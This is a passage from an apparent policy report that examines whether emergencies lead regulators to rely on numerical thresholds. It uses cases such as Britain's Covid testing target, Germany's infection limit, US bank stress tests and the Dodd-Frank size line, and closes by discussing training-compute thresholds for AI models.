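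Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. The congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and seldom checked its calculations closely. A 1936 law required the benefits of each flood-control project to exceed its costs, but in Porter's account the law changed little by itself. The pressure came from electricity companies, which disliked public power stations, and railways, which disliked canals. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain its freight forecasts and interest-rate assumptions.

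The Army Corps of Engineers' worst dispute was with the Bureau of Reclamation, over a dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive assigned the project according to whether irrigation or flood control would benefit more, but the two agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the public fight lasted more than a decade. Officials eventually concluded that only uniform methods could prevent another such fight.

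This happened over years, so it is poor evidence about what officials do within a week. In the first days of an emergency, distrust may fall. Posner and Vermeule argue that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, legislators who knew how little they knew had no real choice but to hand power to the executive. Officials who enjoy that much deference do not need the protection Porter describes. By 2008 the same administration had lost much of its credibility, and it asked Congress for authority instead of claiming to have it already. Congress granted some $700 billion in spending power with wide discretion and added oversight mechanisms, which address distrust without a numerical formula.

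If Porter's mechanism operates in emergencies, numbers should appear after criticism has begun, and mostly in the work of agencies with powerful enemies.

### Courts, rivals and the public

A numerical limit, such as a speed limit, is also easier to enforce than a broad instruction. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), an encyclopedia entry on the economics of law, compares a rule listing the substances a factory may not release with a standard banning "hazardous" releases. Once both sides agree on how to measure, a company that exceeds a numerical limit can argue in court only that the limit itself is unlawful.

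An agency with few inspectors will value a numerical line at any time. To test whether emergencies add to its appeal, a researcher might look for internal legal advice that such a line would survive a challenge, or for more numerical lines where officials expected to be sued. But judges tend to hold back early in an emergency. According to Posner and Vermeule, American courts were conspicuously silent on counterterrorism policy from 2001 to 2004. Zaring (2014) asks why the courts, unlike the president and Congress, did not respond to the financial crisis. Officials who expect judges to defer to them have less reason to write their first order to survive a lawsuit.

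Rivals can check a number too. A company may accept a limit more readily if it can see that its competitors obey it, and a government may do the same when negotiating with another government. This works only if both sides count in the same way, as the Kings River dispute shows. An emergency adds to the pressure to use a number when it forces rivals to agree quickly. Records of negotiators giving up a better criterion because the other side could not verify it would be good evidence for this explanation.

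A minister can also explain a number in one sentence on television. If this influences regulation, limits should tend to be round figures, and qualifications in early drafts should disappear before the announcement. But a minister can explain an order that contains no number just as briefly: "We have ordered this company to withdraw this product." The need for simple explanations can also favour discretion over rules. Posner and Vermeule describe experts who disagreed with one another and could not explain their views even to politicians, and the prevailing conclusion was that the executive needed more discretion.

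### Quantification fixation

Finally, people may give too much weight to anything expressed as a number. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) calls this "quantification fixation". It reports 21 preregistered experiments, eight in the main article (9,303 participants) and 13 in the supplement (13,936 participants).

In each experiment, participants weighed two attributes against each other, usually by choosing between two options that were each better on one of them. The researchers randomly decided which attribute to show as a number and which in words, icons or bars, and tried to keep the information the same. In the first experiment, a five-star hotel cost $400 a night and a three-star hotel cost $100. When the ratings appeared as numbers and the prices as icons, 51.6 per cent of participants chose the five-star hotel, compared with 33.0 per cent when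 the prices appeared as numbers.

The researchers measured the size of such differences with a statistic called h. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The table gives the share of participants who chose the first-named option, depending on which attribute appeared as a number. The last two rows come from *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”*

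| Option | Participants | Its stronger attribute as a number | Its weaker attribute as a number | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with better rating | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% | 0.38 |
| Intern with better management grade | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% | 0.36 |
| Worker with better maths score | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% | 0.25 |
| Charity with better finance score | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% | 0.62 |
| Public project with greater benefit | 1,000 | 85.6% | 58.0% | 0.63 |
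| Used car in better condition | 1,000 | 62.8% | 23.6% | 0.82 |

Some of these choices involved real money. Participants who hired a worker earned a bonus based on that worker's quiz result. The maths score was the better predictor of that result, and participants who saw the other score as a number earned 6 per cent less. In the charity experiment, which used a nationally representative American sample, the researchers donated a dollar to the charity each person picked.

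Another experiment, with 2,000 participants, shows that the distortion comes from mixing formats. Participants chose which of two engineers to promote, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay with the company. The engineer more likely to advance was chosen by 27.9 per cent of participants when both attributes appeared as numbers and by 32.7 per cent when both appeared in words, which was not a statistically significant difference. The share rose to 44.2 per cent when only the chance of advancement appeared as a number, and fell to 21.8 per cent when only the chance of staying did. By analogy, an official with a figure for training compute and a paragraph about alignment might give compute too much weight, and a comparable score for alignment might correct this.

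Chang and colleagues attribute the effect largely to how easily people can compare numbers. In an experiment on public projects, scores such as 75/100 produced the usual effect: 84.1 per cent of participants chose the more beneficial project when benefit was given as a number, compared with 75.0 per cent when efficiency was. When the researchers wrote the same scores as awkward fractions such as 51/68, the difference slightly reversed, with shares of 72.7 and 78.4 per cent. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, but actual skill with numbers made no detectable difference. Few people have a feel for a quantity like 10^26 FLOP, which might weaken the effect, although a legal threshold only requires them to check whether a figure is above or below it.

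None of the experiments tested whether time pressure makes the effect stronger. Every participant in the hotel experiment read that a discount expired that night, so there was no group without a deadline for comparison. In the version of the public-projects experiment shown in the table, everybody had to wait at least ten seconds before choosing, and the effect remained, so very hasty clicking does not explain it. But a ten-second wait is little guide to the difference between a rule written in four days and one written in a year. A proper test would assign deadlines at random and measure whether the gap grew. If the hotel experiment's gap of 18.6 percentage points rose to 30 under a tight deadline, that would support the premise. An unchanged gap would suggest an ordinary bias that officials bring to every decision.

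The participants were also mostly paid survey-takers choosing between options that somebody else had described. They did not have to write a rule or decide what to measure. The researchers designed both attributes to be equally informative, but in regulation the number may be more reliable, in which case an official who gives it more weight is making no mistake. Chang and colleagues also suggest that people may avoid numbers in moral decisions where using them feels distasteful, and some emergencies could involve such decisions.

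### Names, standards and deals

Other features of emergencies push officials away from numbers. A general law has to define whom or what it covers, and a numerical threshold is a convenient way to do so. Emergency powers can remove that need, because an official who may act against a particular company can name it. Posner and Vermeule take this point from Carl Schmitt, a Weimar-era German jurist. Schmitt thought legislatures make general rules in ordinary times, while in a crisis the executive improvises measures for particular people and firms under broad, vague grants of power. In 2008, for example, the American authorities lent to some failing firms and let others fail.

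Two American crises are a narrow basis for a general theory, and Posner and Vermeule acknowledge that in both, Congress cut back what the administration asked for. Still, their account predicts that the first orders in an emergency will contain names and will rarely set numerical thresholds, which conflicts with premise 2.

Scarce information can also favour a broad standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that rules usually cost more to write, because officials must work out the details in advance, while standards cost more to apply. Rules are therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. In an invented example, officials need 300 working days to write a good rule and one day to apply it to each case. A standard takes 20 days to write and 15 days per case. For n cases the costs are:

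- rule: 300 + n days
- standard: 20 + 15n days

The rule and the standard take the same number of days when there are 20 companies to regulate. With five companies, the rule takes 305 days and the standard 95. With a hundred, the rule takes 400 and the standard 1,520. In an emergency, the days before the first order matter especially, which favours the standard even more.

The calculation assumes that somebody researches the rule before setting it. An official who copies a threshold from another law, or picks a round number, might finish in five days, and then the rule takes less work than a standard however many cases arise. Scarce information therefore favours a standard over a carefully researched number, but not over a hasty one. A rule in Kaplow's sense also doesn't have to be numerical; it can be a list of banned substances.

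Direct contact with firms can make both rules and standards unnecessary. *The Dealmaking State* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring, 2016) describes deals with individual firms as the main American response to the financial crisis. It says officials arranged mergers because that was faster than ordinary regulation and a "just barely legal way around" constitutional and administrative barriers. Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* criticises the persistent failure to define clear principles for such interventions. It cites the view of Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve, that the central bank's actions over the investment bank Bear Stearns reached "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers".

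Legal scholars disagree about how far the law restrained these deals. In *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*, a blog post introducing the pair's earlier work, Posner writes that Davidoff and Zaring see legal constraints where he and Vermeule see gaps that the executive exploited. The disagreement matters little for premise 2, because both sides describe officials dealing with firms case by case. The officials surely looked at many figures about each firm, but they did not need a number to decide which firms their policy covered.

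Davidoff Solomon and Zaring point out that deals produce winners and losers with the government's endorsement. Deals also depend on officials knowing whom to call. A government can telephone five well-known AI companies, but if it is worried about anybody who might assemble a large stock of chips, it has no list of names and has to start by counting chips.

### The missing comparison

Emergency rules often use numerical cutoffs, but so do ordinary rules, such as speed limits and tax thresholds. The presence of many numbers in crisis measures therefore does not show that the crisis led officials to use them. Researchers need to compare these measures with similar rules that the same kind of officials made without an emergency.

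Suppose a researcher finds a numerical line in 14 of 20 emergency rules (70 per cent) and in 150 of 200 ordinary rules from the same agencies (75 per cent). Without the ordinary rules, the first figure would have looked like strong support for premise 2. Her collection also omits 30 emergencies that the agencies handled with named orders and private deals, because these were not rules. If she includes them, only 14 of 50 emergency responses (28 per cent) used a numerical line. To compare that figure with calm periods, she would also need to count the named orders and deals the agencies made then.

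Deals also happen in calm periods. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring wrote their paper because Donald Trump, as president-elect, had begun to make deals with individual companies when there was no financial crisis. In one, an air-conditioning company received local tax breaks and promised not to move jobs to Mexico. Deals made in a crisis therefore support the opposing view no better than numbers support premise 2.

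The timing of a law can also mislead. Porter treats the 1936 flood-control law as one step in a long process of formalising how agencies made decisions, but a careless count might list its cost-benefit test as an emergency measure because the law dates from the Great Depression. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes a theory by Charles Calomiris and Stephen Haber in which financial laws come from coalitions of interest groups that can last for decades. If they are right, a number in a crisis law may be one that a coalition had wanted for years.

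Better evidence would come from one agency regulating one subject before, during and after an emergency. The emergency probably mattered if the agency's drafts show that officials considered several criteria and dropped all but the number because they ran out of time, but probably not if the first draft already contained only the number. It would also help to know whether officials replaced the number with a fuller test once they had time. In experiments, researchers could randomly assign real officials short or long deadlines and let them choose between a number, a name and a broad standard.

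### A narrower premise

The studies discussed here do not show that emergencies generally make officials prefer numbers. A conditional version of the claim is more plausible. In an emergency, officials rely on the information and powers they already have, so they turn to a countable measure when their records are numerical and they have to cover parties who are too many to deal with one by one, or whose names they do not know. When they are dealing with a handful of known companies, it is quicker to issue orders to each by name or make deals with them.

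Officials probably become more attracted to numbers after the first few days. Courts and political opponents become more active, other companies ask whether the order applies to them, and officials have to turn a stopgap into something that treats similar cases alike. Porter's mechanism and the enforcement advantages Kaplow describes would then be stronger. This sequence is an inference from their accounts and from Posner and Vermeule's description of crises, and nobody has tested it.

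An emergency could also make numerical limits less well researched, even if governments used them no more often than in calm times. Kaplow's rule-maker commissions studies to find out where a safe threshold lies, but an official with four days does not have time to do that.

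## What regulators counted in past emergencies

A pandemic and two banking crises provide cases for testing this narrower premise. In spring 2020 the British and German governments each guided their response by a single number, much as premise 2 predicts. American banking regulation fits the premise badly. In early 2009 regulators spent ten weeks producing better capital figures instead of relying on the ones they already had. Legislators later set the best-known size limit in American banking law, but they had more than a year to choose it.

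### A hundred thousand tests a day

Britain was carrying out about 10,000 coronavirus tests a day at the start of April 2020. In *Health and Social Care Secretary's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, Matt Hancock, the health secretary, promised 100,000 a day by the end of the month (Hancock, 2020). He said in the same speech that his "ultimate goal" was for anyone who needed a test to have one. Outsiders could check a daily total, but they could hardly check whether everyone who needed a test had one, because need depends on who has been exposed and what a result would change.

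The target was also a management tool. John Newton, who coordinated the testing programme, said on the eve of the deadline that it was meant to motivate people and, more importantly, that officials had calculated they would need roughly that many tests for the next phase of the epidemic. In *A testing target*, Newton (2020) also conceded that limitless testing would not have prevented the March lockdown. Hancock later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he had visited a public laboratory where two people were pipetting samples by hand, proud that they had doubled their capacity. He thought the country needed to multiply its capacity many times over, and a target of 100,000 at least made clear that doubling was not enough.

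Officials had not settled what they were counting. On the day of Hancock's speech the prime minister's office tweeted a pledge to test 100,000 *people* a day, while a government document two days later referred to tests conducted, as Full Fact (2020), a fact-checking charity, pointed out. On 1 May Hancock announced 122,347 tests for the previous day. That total included 27,497 kits sent to people's homes and 12,872 sent to hospitals and other sites, and BBC News' *Coronavirus* noted that people might not have used them yet. The figures in Full Fact's *Has the government really hit 100,000 tests a day* show how much depended on the definition:

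| What is counted for 30 April 2020 | Number | Above 100,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests processed, plus kits sent out | 122,347 | Yes |
| Tests processed | 81,978 | No |
| People tested | 73,191 | No |

A third of the headline figure was therefore kits in transit or waiting to be used. PoliticsHome, citing the trade magazine HSJ, reported that the health department's most senior official had approved a change so that home kits counted once they were posted. Hancock said he did not recognise the claim, and Newton denied that the method had changed, according to The Independent's *100,000 daily UK coronavirus tests target has been met and exceeded*. Whether or not the method changed, counting kits when they were posted raised the total without showing whether anyone was infected. In effect, the government was gaming its own figure, which is unusual.

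The daily figure fell back to 76,500 on 3 May, according to The Conversation's *Coronavirus*. Three days later the government said it aimed for 200,000 tests a day by the end of the month. On 11 May Sir David Norgrove, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, the official watchdog, wrote to Hancock to ask whether the target referred to testing capacity, tests administered, results received or people tested. He also warned that a single national total could hide useful operational detail (Norgrove, 2020). At the end of May Hancock declared that the target had been met, but he was counting capacity. Laboratories could handle 200,000 tests a day, but the country carried out just over 115,000 that day, according to City A.M.'s *UK statistics watchdog hits out at government use of coronavirus testing data*.

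Norgrove's second letter, on 2 June, said much more bluntly that officials apparently wanted to present the biggest total they could, "even at the expense of understanding". He thought good testing data would help people understand where infections were occurring and show how well officials were managing the programme. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *COVID-19 testing data* also found that the published figures were not clear or complete enough for either purpose. Hancock replied that his department had built the programme very quickly to meet an urgent need. That August, the department removed about 1.3 million tests from its running total of tests "made available", citing better data collection.

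Still, laboratories processed about eight times as many tests on 30 April as they had on a typical day a month earlier. This expansion addressed a real shortage. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) blamed a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity for the halt in widespread community testing by March 2020, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. It is harder to say how much of the growth was due to the target, because the government had already begun building large new laboratories when Hancock announced it. Hancock argued on 1 May that ambitious goals have a "galvanising effect" in a crisis (ITV News, *Matt Hancock confirms 100,000 coronavirus testing target met*, 2020), and the speed of the expansion is at least consistent with that.

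In written evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, one witness thought the government's concentration on 100,000 tests had made it difficult to assess and introduce new methods. The witness described how sewage from schools and other institutions might have served as an early screen, showing where to send testing teams. A sewage sample can cover a whole school, but it would have added at most one to the daily count.

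This partly supports premise 2. Hancock chose a countable goal under pressure, after weeks of public criticism, as Porter's account of numbers as a defence against distrust would predict. But British health ministers were fond of numerical targets long before the pandemic. Since 2004 hospitals had had a target that emergency patients should wait no more than four hours, and researchers had found hospitals gaming that one too. The emergency may have made the target larger and its deadline shorter without making ministers any more likely to set one.

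### Fifty infections per 100,000

On 6 May 2020 Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of Germany's sixteen states agreed to let the states lift many of their Covid-19 restrictions, subject to an "emergency brake". Any district that recorded more than 50 new infections per 100,000 inhabitants within seven days would have to restrict public life again.

The leaders wanted to keep infections traceable. Merkel explained that up to roughly 50 new cases a week per 100,000 inhabitants, local health offices could still find and quarantine each infected person's contacts, but that beyond this level they would lose track. The states had earlier agreed to provide a tracing team of five people for every 20,000 inhabitants, so at the limit each team would receive ten new cases a week, each with a list of contacts to telephone. That workload is plausible, but the limit was a political judgement rather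 than a measured breaking point, and some offices would have been overwhelmed sooner than others.

German law already required laboratories and doctors to report infections to the health offices, which passed the reports to the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, so nobody had to design a new survey to get the number. The agreement also left room for local knowledge, since a district could restrict a single place, such as a care home or slaughterhouse, if the outbreak was confined to it. Of the four cases, this one most clearly supports the idea that officials in a hurry use the figures already on file.

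By late October 2020 Germany as a whole had passed the limit of 50 new infections per 100,000 people in a week, and many health offices could no longer trace every contact. The limit had been meant to mark the point where tracing would break down, so its original purpose no longer applied. Parliament still wrote it into the Infection Protection Act in November, along with a lower step at 35. From then on politicians and the public mostly used the infection rate as an early warning of how full the hospitals would be. This worked reasonably well because a fairly stable share of infected people became seriously ill a week or two later, but nobody had recalculated the limit for this new use.

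Vaccination then weakened the link between the infection rate and the number of Covid patients in intensive care. The rate peaked just below 200 in December 2020, and intensive-care numbers peaked at about 5,700 shortly afterwards. In late November 2021, with most adults vaccinated, the rate passed 450, yet the intensive-care peak that followed was just under 5,000. There were thus roughly 29 intensive-care patients for each point of the infection rate in the first winter and 11 in the second. Vaccination does not explain the whole change, because schools were by then testing pupils regularly and finding mild cases that would have gone unnoticed a year earlier, and different variants were circulating. Nobody was trying to evade the rule, so this is a clear case of drift.

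In August 2021 Germany's health minister, Jens Spahn, said publicly that the infection limit of 50 was no longer useful. In September Parliament made the main yardstick the number of Covid patients admitted to hospital per 100,000 inhabitants in seven days. Under the amended law, the states were also to consider infections by age group, intensive-care capacity and the number of people vaccinated, and to set their own limits. In November the federal and state leaders agreed on common limits of 3, 6 and 9 admissions, with stricter rules for unvaccinated people at each step.

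The new measure was closer to what officials cared about, but hospitals reported admissions late. The first figure published for any week was therefore too low and kept rising for weeks afterwards, just when a government needed to know whether to act. The Robert Koch Institute began to publish a statistical correction for the delay. The figure also included people admitted for unrelated reasons, such as a broken leg, who happened to test positive. Infection counts were available earlier but were a weaker measure of illness, and the German authorities ended up using both.

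Sixteen months passed between the emergency brake and the new law. For most of that time, using the old number as a warning did no obvious harm, and replacing it before vaccination had changed the relationship would have achieved little. It is more worrying that politicians kept quoting 50 after the reason for it had gone. Nobody can say how long they would have continued if vaccination had not forced them to reconsider.

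### Looking inside nineteen banks

In early 2009, hardly anyone believed the capital ratios that American banks reported to regulators. These ratios measure a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything, as a share of its assets. Citigroup reported a main capital ratio of 11.9 per cent at the end of 2008, almost twice what regulators required of a "well-capitalised" bank, even though the government had rescued it twice in two months. Investors wanted to know how much each bank would lose if the recession got worse and whether it would survive, which the ratio did not show.

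The Federal Reserve and other regulators tried to estimate this through the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, which began on 25 February 2009. It covered the 19 bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held about two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system. More than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists took part. Regulators published the method on 24 April and the results for each bank by name on 7 May.

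The regulators began with two scenarios for 2009 and 2010. In the harsher one, the economy shrank by 3.3 per cent and house prices fell by 22 per cent in 2009, and unemployment averaged 10.3 per cent in 2010. Each of the 19 banks projected its own losses under both scenarios, by loan type, and gave the regulators detailed data on its holdings. Because banks had every reason to be optimistic, the regulators compared the projections with one another, with their own models and with indicative ranges, and changed those they found too optimistic. For ordinary mortgages in the harsher scenario, the indicative range was losses of 7 to 8.5 per cent over two years. The regulators then estimated each bank's earnings over the period and calculated how much capital it would have left at the end of 2010. A bank passed if its main capital ratio would still be at least 6 per cent and the part made up of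 common shares, which absorb losses most reliably, would be at least 4 per cent.

In the harsher scenario, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years. Ten of them would need more capital, $185 billion in total as of the end of 2008. Since then they had reduced that gap by $110 billion by selling businesses, converting other securities into common shares and earning more than expected, so the regulators told them to raise the remaining $75 billion. Bank of America had to raise the most, $33.9 billion. Nine of the ten banks raised the money within the six months allowed. GMAC, a car lender, did not, and the Treasury put in $3.8 billion.

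Many accounts treat the release of the stress test results as a turning point. Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley were selling new shares the next day. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in a 2013 speech that anxious investors got from the test the credible information about losses that they craved. In 2010, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had used share prices to test that belief in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*. They found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short of capital, but not by how much. Shares of banks with unexpectedly large gaps did worse. Investors therefore learned something new from the test, though less than its reputation suggests.

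Other things were also restoring confidence. Share prices had been rising since early March, two months before the results. The Treasury had promised capital to any of the 19 banks that could not raise it privately, and a test is more reassuring when a bank that fails it will be rescued. The Wall Street Journal reported that banks had bargained with regulators over the final figures and that Bank of America's capital shortfall had started above $50 billion. The bad-case scenario was also less harsh than regulators had hoped. It assumed unemployment of 8.9 per cent in 2009, and the actual average was 9.3 per cent.

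A European test the following year shows how much depended on how regulators ran it. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and reported that seven had failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

The American test is an awkward case for premise 2. Officials in a severe emergency had a convenient figure they could have used at once, but they chose to spend ten weeks estimating something hard to observe. They did use a simple number, $100 billion in assets, to decide which banks to test. Few people seem to have objected, since banks above that line only faced closer examination. Officials also started with advantages they could not have built in ten weeks. Examiners already worked inside these banks, with a legal right to see the loan books, and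 regulators had decades of data on how often borrowers default.

### The $50 billion line

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis, in July 2010. The Act required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter rules on capital, cash reserves and stress tests to every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. Legislators wanted to single out banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system, and they used size as the measure.

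The sequence is the reverse of what premise 2 predicts. In June 2009, with the crisis still fresh, the Treasury had proposed that the Federal Reserve pick out such firms by judging their size, leverage and interconnectedness together. The flat line for banks arrived over the following year, as the proposal went through Congress. It looks like an ordinary product of legislation: a number gave banks certainty about who was covered, and it spared the Federal Reserve an argument with each of them. (For financial firms that are not banks, the Act kept a broad standard and left the choice to a council of regulators.)

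Complaints about the line began early. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, came to think it was too low. The Office of Financial Research, which the Act created within the Treasury, argued in a 2017 paper that size alone does not identify systemically important banks, and it preferred a score that also covers complexity and connections to other firms. The line also affected behaviour. New York Community Bancorp told investors that it was managing its balance sheet to stay under $50 billion, and it ended 2017 at about $49 billion. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what one thinks the line was for. The bank was smaller than it would otherwise have been, but a lender with $49 billion is hardly safer than one with $51 billion.

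In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank rules to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion where it saw a reason to. The Federal Reserve used this discretion sparingly. In 2019 it sorted large banks into four categories and eased the requirements for most of them. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015, when his bank had about $40 billion in assets. By the end of 2021 its parent company had $211 billion.

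Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to pull their money out. They withdrew $42 billion in one day and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, published a review seven weeks later. He blamed the bank's managers first and then the Fed's own supervisors, who had been slow to see the problems and act on them. He also said that the lighter rules and the change in attitude that came with them had weakened supervision. His staff estimated that under the pre-2019 rules on cash and easily sold assets, the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the requirement in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February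 2023, shortfalls that would have required a response.

Randal Quarles, who had held Barr's post when the Federal Reserve wrote the 2019 rules, denied that they had contributed to the failure. A fair amount supports his view. The official stress tests of those years mostly assumed that interest rates would fall in a recession, so an extra test might well have made the bank look healthy. Supervisors also had grounds to intervene, since the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. Stricter rules would probably have revealed the trouble earlier, but it is uncertain whether they would have prevented the run.

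The weaknesses that brought down Silicon Valley Bank were quite easy to measure. Its published accounts showed paper losses of about $15 billion on bonds it meant to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity, and banks report their uninsured deposits every quarter. A more sophisticated score for systemic importance might not have helped, because the bank was a fairly simple business with few ties to other banks and would have scored low. Legislators had argued for years about where to set the size threshold, but no rule was tied to these two better warning signs, which were both in public filings.

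Officials ignored the $250 billion asset threshold once the emergency came. On 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer declared that the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, a New York lender with about $110 billion in assets, threatened the financial system, and they protected every depositor at both. Both banks were below the threshold. The power officials used has no minimum bank size, and they exercised it by naming the two banks, as Posner and Vermeule's account of crises would predict.

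### The dog and the frisbee

A simple number may still be a good way to regulate. The best-known argument for this is *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech to central bankers in August 2012 by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that regulators facing a complicated financial system should use similarly simple rules. International rules on bank capital had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in the version agreed after the crisis, and they doubted that the extra pages had made banks much safer.

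Their main evidence compares two ways of measuring capital:

- leverage ratio = capital / total assets
- risk-weighted ratio = capital / (sum of each asset × its risk weight)

The risk weights are meant to make the second ratio more accurate, since a government bond is safer than a loan to a restaurant, but they can also mislead. Suppose two banks each have $100 billion in assets. The first holds $80 billion of top-rated mortgage securities, weighted at 20 per cent, and $20 billion of business loans, weighted at 100 per cent, so its weighted assets are 16 + 20 = $36 billion. With $3 billion of capital, it has a risk-weighted ratio of 8.3 per cent and a leverage ratio of 3 per cent. The second holds only business loans and has $7 billion of capital, so both its ratios are 7 per cent. The first bank appears safer on the risk-weighted ratio, but if its mortgage securities lose 5 per cent of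 their value, it loses $4 billion, which is more than its capital, and becomes insolvent.

Haldane and Madouros examined about 100 large international banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, to see which ratio would have distinguished those that later failed or needed rescue. The leverage ratio did so to a statistically significant degree, but the risk-weighted ratio did not. The Bank of England (2012), summarizing the speech, adds that simple ratios, including ones based on a bank's market value, also outperformed models that combined many indicators. The proposed explanation is that a complex rule has many weights to estimate and large bank failures are rare, so the estimates partly fit chance features of past failures and predict badly. With plenty of data, the complex rule should predict as well as the simple one.

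In 2014 a larger study by David Aikman and seven co-authors, *Taking uncertainty seriously*, used 116 banks from 25 countries and again found that the leverage ratio did better than the risk-weighted one. Half of the team came from the same central bank. Kwak (2012), a law professor commenting soon after the speech, wrote that one side of the dispute thought simple limits were easier to monitor and harder to game, while the other thought a complicated world needed complicated rules.

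The best reply to Haldane and Madouros comes from Goodhart's law. Before the crisis, most countries outside North America had no leverage requirement, so most of the banks in the sample were managing their business to satisfy the risk-weighted ratio, by buying the kind of low-weight securities in the example above. It is unsurprising, then, that the leverage ratio was still meaningful when the risk-weighted ratio no longer was. If the leverage ratio became the binding limit, banks would have a reason to move into riskier assets, since a government bond and a restaurant loan would then need the same capital. Haldane and Madouros suggested keeping risk weights and putting the two ratios on an equal footing.

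Later work supports something like that compromise. In *The more the merrier?*, Buckmann and colleagues (2021) tested simple cut-offs on data for global banks from 2005 and 2006. Combining the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding caught a high share of the later failures, with fewer false alarms than any of the three alone. A rule using these three numbers is still far simpler than the 616 pages.

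A bank can also be in danger despite a good leverage ratio. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had a ratio of about 8 per cent at the end of 2022, which would have put it among the safer banks in the 2006 sample. Total assets also depend on accounting rules. American rules let banks offset many derivative contracts against each other and international rules mostly do not, so the same bank can report much larger total assets under international rules.

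This evidence supports simple measures that have been tested against the outcome regulators care about, but not simple numbers chosen because they were available. Haldane and Madouros started from bank failure and checked which measure had predicted it. Nobody had done that for the $50 billion line or for 100,000 tests, and the German limit had a reasoned basis only for contact tracing.

### Four cases out of how many?

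These four cases are famous, three of them because of a number, so they cannot show how often governments in a hurry rely on one. Reporting that two of the four fit the pattern would mean nothing. The cases also come from three rich democracies with working statistical offices and a press that checks official figures. Norgrove could write to a minister and publish the letter, and in another country the figure of 122,347 might have gone unchallenged.

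These cases can rule out some claims. The stress test refutes the idea that officials in an emergency *always* settle for what they can count at once. The German limit shows that a number adopted in haste can be replaced, though replacing it took a change that everybody could see. Comparisons within a case are more informative than the tally of cases. American authorities proposed a broad judgement in 2009, Congress gave them a size threshold in 2010, and the same authorities acted on named institutions in 2023. This suggests that the threshold owed more to ordinary legislating than to panic.

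It is harder to establish why the stress test went differently. The regulators had only 19 firms to assess, ten weeks to do it, and examiners already working inside the firms. Hancock had four weeks and a country of 67 million people, and most of the laboratories he needed had not been built. Any of these differences could explain why one government estimated the quantity it cared about while the other counted test kits it had mailed. Because all of them favored the stress test, we can't tell from four cases which ones mattered.

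## Training compute as a stand-in for danger

An official who needed a numerical threshold for AI in a hurry could use an existing one. Since 2023, governments on both sides of the Atlantic have written training compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP into orders and statutes, so these figures are already available, much as infection reports were in Germany in 2020. Their usefulness would depend on how closely training compute tracks what a model can do, and for how long.

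### How to count to 10^26

Developers can estimate training compute from two figures they choose before they start. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the short words and pieces of words that make up the training text. The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

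6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the 10^25 line in the European Union's AI Act and below the 10^26 line in California's law. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count.)

The other method is to count chips. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Large training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of top speed, so the model above would occupy 25,000 such chips for about 19 weeks. A cloud company that rents out the chips can make this calculation from its own records without seeing the model.

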